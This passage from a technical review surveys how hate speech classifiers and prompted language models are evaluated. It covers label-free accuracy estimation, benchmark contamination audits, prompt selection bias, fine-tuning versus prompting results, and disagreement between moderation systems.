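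All of these methods estimate accuracy, but a moderation team needs a different score. Hate speech is so rare in HateDay that an accuracy estimate off by even 2 points would be too imprecise to tell a good classifier from a program that never flags anything.

### Benchmarks and methods from 2025 and 2026

*ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared ten methods for estimating accuracy without labels, using 29 datasets and 1,444 trained models. Only two of the datasets, Amazon reviews and CivilComments, contain text. The benchmark measures how well each method ranks models by accuracy, using a rank correlation that is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0 for no relation. A high correlation does not mean the estimates are accurate, because a method that estimated 90%, 91% and 92% for models with true accuracies of 50%, 60% and 70% would score 1.

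Most methods did well on images with artificial blur or noise, which earlier studies had used most often, and much worse on natural shifts. On the text datasets, only two methods had correlations above 0.7. ATC's were 0.75 on Amazon and 0.81 on CivilComments, and agreement's were 0.81 and 0.82. Difference of confidence had a slightly negative correlation on both. The CivilComments result may be weak evidence about shifts, because the test set is as large as the full set of comments from the randomly chosen test articles. If Yu and colleagues ranked models by plain accuracy on the whole test set, the test was close to an ordinary held-out test.

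Three image datasets with strong shortcuts were among the hardest for these methods. In one of them, most blond people in the training photographs are women, and the test photographs show blond men. Models misclassify these men's hair colour with high confidence, which causes errors in any method that relies on confidence. The problem did not recur when Yu and colleagues tested the methods on groups of images without such a shortcut. Shortcuts therefore inflate the held-out score and can also make it harder to correct.

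Some methods give a model a higher score when its predictions are spread evenly over the classes. Deng, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals*, compared 12 measures on image datasets and favoured one of this type, the nuclear norm, which is high when predictions are confident and varied. They caution that such measures may work less well when classes are very unequal in size. On a feed with 0.7% hate speech, a good classifier should assign nearly every post to one class, which would lower its score. In ODP-Bench, the nuclear norm had a correlation of −0.78 on CivilComments, so it tended to rank better models lower.

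*ALSA* (Liu, Baktashmotlagh and colleagues, 2025) replaces ATC's single threshold with a more flexible rule. It uses a model's raw output scores, before they are converted into probabilities, and learns from labelled data which regions of these scores tend to contain correct predictions. The estimated accuracy is the average probability of being correct over the new examples. On two groups of Amazon reviews, the better of its two formulas on these data was off by 1.0 and 1.2 points, compared with 5.9 and 5.8 for ATC. ATC's error in Garg and colleagues' Amazon test was only 1.6 points, so even on reviews from one website its reliability seems to depend on the model and the groups chosen. Amazon reviews are the only text in ALSA's results. Because the method learns the reliable regions from old labels, it also cannot detect that the right labels have changed.

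In *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) estimate a model's accuracy by combining its predictions with those of CLIP, a general image model, and measuring how closely the model's own predictions match the combined ones. Their estimates were off by 6.5 points on average, barely better than the 6.7 of the next best method, and all the datasets consisted of images. A version for hate speech could use a general language model in place of CLIP, but that model would have to apply the platform's own definition of hate.

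## Language models that were never trained on the dataset

A large language model has already learned from a huge collection of text, so a developer can now skip the training step and send it each post with an instruction such as "Is this post hate speech? Answer yes or no." Researchers call this zero-shot prompting when the instruction contains no labelled examples.

A language model that isn't trained on the dataset needs no random split, so every labelled post can be used for testing. It also has no training part from which to learn that tweets about a cooking show tend to be sexist. If the developer fixed the prompt in advance and the model never saw the labels, Hoeffding's inequality applies, and the score is a sound estimate of accuracy on P, the distribution behind the dataset.

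The score can still overstate future performance. The test posts and their labels may have been in the model's training data, the developer may have chosen the prompt or threshold using the test set, and P may differ from the posts the model will classify in use.

### Contamination

Contamination is an overlap between a benchmark and a model's training data. *From Specialization to Generalization* (Edman, Dementieva and Fraser, 2026) distinguishes text contamination, where the training data includes the benchmark's posts, from text-label contamination, where it also includes their labels. The paper considers text contamination highly likely for hate speech, because most datasets consist of public posts. Text-label contamination is harder to assess. Anyone can download the Davidson data with texts and labels together, but Waseem and Hovy's original file lacks the texts, so a model could not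 learn the label of any tweet from it.

If a model has memorised the labels of a share c of the test posts and has an accuracy of a on the rest, its measured accuracy is

c + (1 − c)a

If a model has memorized the labels of 20% of the test posts and classifies 75% of the rest correctly, it scores 80%, but its accuracy on new posts of the same kind is still 75%. If its training data also included the dataset's training split, the model could have learned the dataset's shortcuts too, which would remove the main advantage of prompting.

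When a training corpus is public, researchers can search it for benchmark text. The usual test looks for word sequences that occur in both the benchmark and the corpus. *A Survey on Data Contamination for Large Language Models* (2025) traces this test to Brown and colleagues (2020). *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) searched four open corpora for exact copies of the inputs of 82 datasets. It ignored the labels because they can appear in many formats. An exact search also misses a post with one word changed.

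Most companies do not publish their training data, so auditors have to look for signs of contamination in the model's behaviour. Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, tested three methods:

1. LLM Dataset Inference compares the suspect texts with reference texts that the model has never seen. It computes measures of how predictable each text is to the model, combines them, and tests whether the suspect texts are more predictable on the whole.
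2. Post-Hoc Dataset Inference creates its own reference texts. A second model writes new endings for half of the documents, and the test checks whether the predictability measures help to tell real endings from generated ones.
3. CoDeC places another example from the same dataset before each text. This usually makes an unfamiliar text easier to predict, but it may not help if the model trained on the dataset. The contamination score is the share of texts that become harder to predict.

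Only 201 of 335 verdicts were correct. On models with public training data, Dataset Inference was right in 28 of 32 cases. CoDeC flagged every set of texts, whether or not the model had seen them, so it was right in half of the cases.

Dataset Inference failed on the language model OLMo 2. The developers of OLMo 2 had trained it on the training part of GSM8K, a set of maths problems, but not on two other benchmarks, MMLU and DROP. At every model size, the method flagged the training parts of all three benchmarks and none of the test parts. Zarzecki and colleagues suggest that the training and test parts differ in difficulty, style or construction. The method assumes that suspect and reference texts come from the same distribution, so a difference in distribution can look like contamination.

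None of their benchmarks concerned hate speech, but hate speech datasets would pose the same problem. An auditor could be sure that a model had never seen posts written after its release, but those posts would also cover new topics. A better reference set would be a random part of the original dataset that its creators had never published.

Evaluation can itself spread a dataset. *Leak, Cheat, Repeat* (2024) lists benchmarks that leaked to ChatGPT and grades how much of each did.

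### Choosing a prompt on the test set

Small changes to a prompt can affect a model's performance. Edman and colleagues found that letting a model answer with a letter instead of a category's full name improved performance substantially. Developers therefore try several prompts, and if they pick the one with the highest test score, that score tends to overstate performance, just as it does when they pick the best of several models.

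Suppose 20 prompts all have a true accuracy of 80% and a developer tests each one on the same 500 posts. If the prompts' errors were independent, the best prompt would score about 83% on average. Prompts for the same model tend to fail on the same posts, so the best score is usually closer to 80%.

Choosing between models in this way carries the same risk. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) compared detectors of toxic posts on a sample of 766 human-labelled posts and selected GPT-5.4-mini because it agreed best with the labels. Its Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.72. This figure is probably a little too high because it comes from the same sample used to select the model.

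Tuning a prompt on one dataset can also fit it to that dataset's labeling rules. An instruction to treat every racial slur as hateful should help on the Waseem and Hovy data but hurt on the Davidson data, because their rules on slurs differ. Testing on a fresh sample from the dataset used for tuning would not reveal the problem, because the prompt does work better on that dataset.

Published comparisons can also understate how well prompted models perform. Edman and colleagues wrote their prompts by hand without optimising them, and they warn that the results do not show the best that prompting can do.

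### Prompting compared with fine-tuning

*The Cross-Domain Generalization Cost of Offensive Language Detection* (2026) reports that in earlier comparisons, prompted models matched fine-tuned ones on some hate speech benchmarks, but a study of 16 text classification datasets found that fine-tuned models did better on most of them.

Edman and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on a combination of 36 English datasets with about 650,000 examples. They tested it on 17 tasks from nine of the datasets. They also trained nine other versions, each without the training data from one of those nine. The table gives macro F1 on the five tasks in which the model only has to decide whether a post is hateful, offensive, sexist or misogynous.

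| Test dataset | Qwen3-4B, prompted | GPT-5-mini, prompted | Qwen3-4B, fine-tuned without this dataset | Qwen3-4B, fine-tuned with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMI18 (misogyny) | 59.8% | 70.9% | 78.4% | 81.0% |
| EDOS (sexism) | 66.7% | 73.0% | 76.0% | 83.7% |
| HASOC19 (hate or offence) | 71.5% | 72.7% | 70.3% | 76.7% |
| HatEval (women and immigrants) | 58.1% | 66.8% | 52.5% | 56.8% |
| OffensEval20 (offence) | 80.8% | 89.7% | 88.8% | 92.8% |
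| Average | 67.4% | 74.6% | 73.2% | 78.2% |

Fine-tuning raised Qwen's average by about 11 points, but by only 6 when the test dataset was left out of training. GPT-5-mini, which the researchers did not fine-tune, did slightly better than the version of Qwen that had not trained on the test dataset. Because the two models differ, this does not show that prompting is better than fine-tuning.

Over all 17 tasks, the four averages are 50.4, 55.3, 56.4 and 70.3. The gaps are larger because many of the other tasks use categories specific to one dataset, whose meanings are hard to infer from their names. On HateXplain's three classes, for example, GPT-5-mini scored 40.8% and the fully trained model scored 69.5%.

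Some of those extra points may reflect agreement with doubtful labels. *HateXScore* (Hu and Lee, 2026) describes a HateXplain post for which a model gave a coherent reason for its answer, but the answer was counted as wrong only because it differed from a debatable label.

HatEval is unusual because a version of Qwen trained only on its training set scored 55.7% on its official test set, less than the same model scored with a prompt and without that training. This suggests that the official test set differs from the training set in a way that a randomly held-out test set would not.

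Fine-tuning can also help a weak model on unfamiliar datasets. In *Toward Generalized Cross-Lingual Hateful Language Detection with Web-Scale Data*, fine-tuning the very small Llama3.2-1B on seven datasets raised its F1 by 10 points on those datasets and by 5 on nine others. But Edman and colleagues found that Qwen fine-tuned on English data scored lower at classification in other languages than the prompted model.

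### A checklist instead of one question

*xList-Hate* (Girón, Miralles and colleagues, 2026) tests a method between prompting and fine-tuning. It replaces the question "Is this hate speech?" with ten narrower ones, such as whether the post targets a protected group, contains a slur, dehumanises the group, or quotes hateful language without endorsing it. A language model answers each question separately with yes or no, and a decision tree trained on a labelled dataset turns the ten answers into a verdict.

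The tree receives only ten yes/no answers, which allow 1,024 combinations. It never receives the text itself, so it cannot use the name of a television show or an author's favourite phrase as a shortcut. It can still adapt to a dataset's definition of hate speech, for example by learning whether a slur is enough for a text to be labelled hateful.

The researchers compared the checklist with a plain prompt and with fine-tuning. They trained on HateXplain, Measuring Hate Speech, and a dataset of posts from the white supremacist forum Stormfront, and used ETHOS and HateCheck only for testing. The table gives AUC, averaged over seven language models with 3 to 27 billion parameters. "Elsewhere" means training on one of the other datasets.

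| Test dataset | Plain prompt | Checklist, trained elsewhere | Fine-tuned elsewhere | Checklist, same dataset | Fine-tuned, same dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HateXplain | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| Measuring Hate Speech | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| Stormfront | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| ETHOS | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.86 | – | – |
| HateCheck | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.92 | – | – |

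The plain prompt had the lowest AUC on all five test sets, even compared with models fine-tuned on a different dataset. For these models, simple prompting did worse on HateXplain without doing better elsewhere. Although HateXplain has been public since 2020, the low score on it makes it unlikely that the models had memorised many of its labels.

Held-out scores predicted performance on unfamiliar datasets more reliably for the checklist than for the fine-tuned models. Training on a different dataset lowered the fine-tuned models' AUC by 9 to 14 points, but the checklist's by only 3 to 4. The checklist performed no better overall on unfamiliar datasets, where both methods averaged 0.84.

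Some individual results were far worse than the averages. Mistral-24B, fine-tuned on HateXplain, had an AUC of 0.92 on that dataset's test set but 0.52 on HateCheck, which is close to guessing. With the checklist, the same model trained on the same data reached 0.95 on HateCheck. But after training on Measuring Hate Speech, a large and varied dataset, fine-tuned models did better than the checklist on unfamiliar data at nearly every model size.

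Girón and colleagues emphasise relative AUC, which is the AUC on new data divided by the AUC on the original dataset. This ratio favours methods that score low on the original dataset. After fine-tuning on HateXplain, DeBERTa had an AUC of 0.15 on that dataset, far worse than guessing. It averaged 0.29 on other datasets, which gave it the highest relative AUC in the comparison, 194%.

### Different models, different definitions

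A prompted model applies the idea of hate speech it acquired in training unless the prompt supplies another. In *Model-Dependent Moderation*, Fasching and Lelkes (2025) compared seven systems, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Perspective. They generated 958,500 hateful sentences by combining "all" or "some" with one of 125 groups, a hostile phrase and, in most cases, a call to action. They deliberately gave the language models no definition of hate.

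The average score, from 0 to 1, ranged from 0.514 for Perspective to 0.943 for Mistral's moderation service. Part of this range arises because the services scale their scores differently. Mistral's service flagged sentences that scored above about 0.63, while OpenAI's used a cut-off of about 0.40, so two services can score a sentence differently and still make the same decision.

Other differences are too large for that explanation. Mistral's service gave positive sentences about "alt-right members" an average score of 0.957, while GPT-4o gave them 0.000. Mistral's service also scored praise of white nationalists above 0.99, while OpenAI's service scored it 0.02. Fasching and Lelkes infer that some systems rely heavily on which group a sentence mentions.

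Disagreement sets a limit on accuracy even without labels. When two systems give opposite yes/no answers about a post, exactly one of them is wrong under any given rule. Therefore

error of system 1 + error of system 2 ≥ share of posts on which they disagree

If two systems disagree on 20% of a platform's posts, at least one is wrong on 10% or more of them, whichever definition of hate speech the platform uses. We can't estimate how often systems would disagree on a real feed from the template sentences, and the systems tested are now old. But the results show why a model that scores well on one benchmark may not do well on a platform with other rules. The score partly measures how closely the model's definition of hate speech matches the benchmark's.

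### Newer models and live posts

Even a prompted model with no contamination and a fixed prompt can have low precision where harmful posts are rare. *Are Open-Weight LLMs Ready for Social Media Moderation?* (2026) tested models on 3,306 real Bluesky posts covering several kinds of harmful content. The leading proprietary models found 72% to 98% of the harmful posts and wrongly flagged 1% to 7% of the others. If these false positive rates also held for hate speech at HateDay's prevalence of 0.7%, a model with 90% recall would have a precision of about 39% at a false positive rate of 1%, and about 8% at a rate of 7%.

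GPT-5.1's low precision in the 2026 study by Tonneau and colleagues is more direct evidence, because they ran it on real tweets without training it for the task. As in HateDay, many of the detectors' false alarms were offensive tweets. On average, such tweets made up 38% of the top 0.5% of tweets by hate score.

These figures, and the weaker results of the small language models tested in HateDay, cannot be assumed to apply to the strongest models of late 2026. Research on hate speech often lags behind model releases. *'Ghaib in Translation' aka Unseen Harm* (August 2026) still tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. GPT-6 Sol has scores on HateCheck and on two datasets of real posts, but they do not show its precision when fewer than 1% of posts are hateful.

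A test of a newer model would need to include randomly sampled posts and score them separately from posts chosen because they were likely to be harmful. *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (2026) does this. It reports one F1 score for random posts, others for moderated and "near-moderated" posts, and accuracy on a set of safe posts, where every flag is a false alarm.
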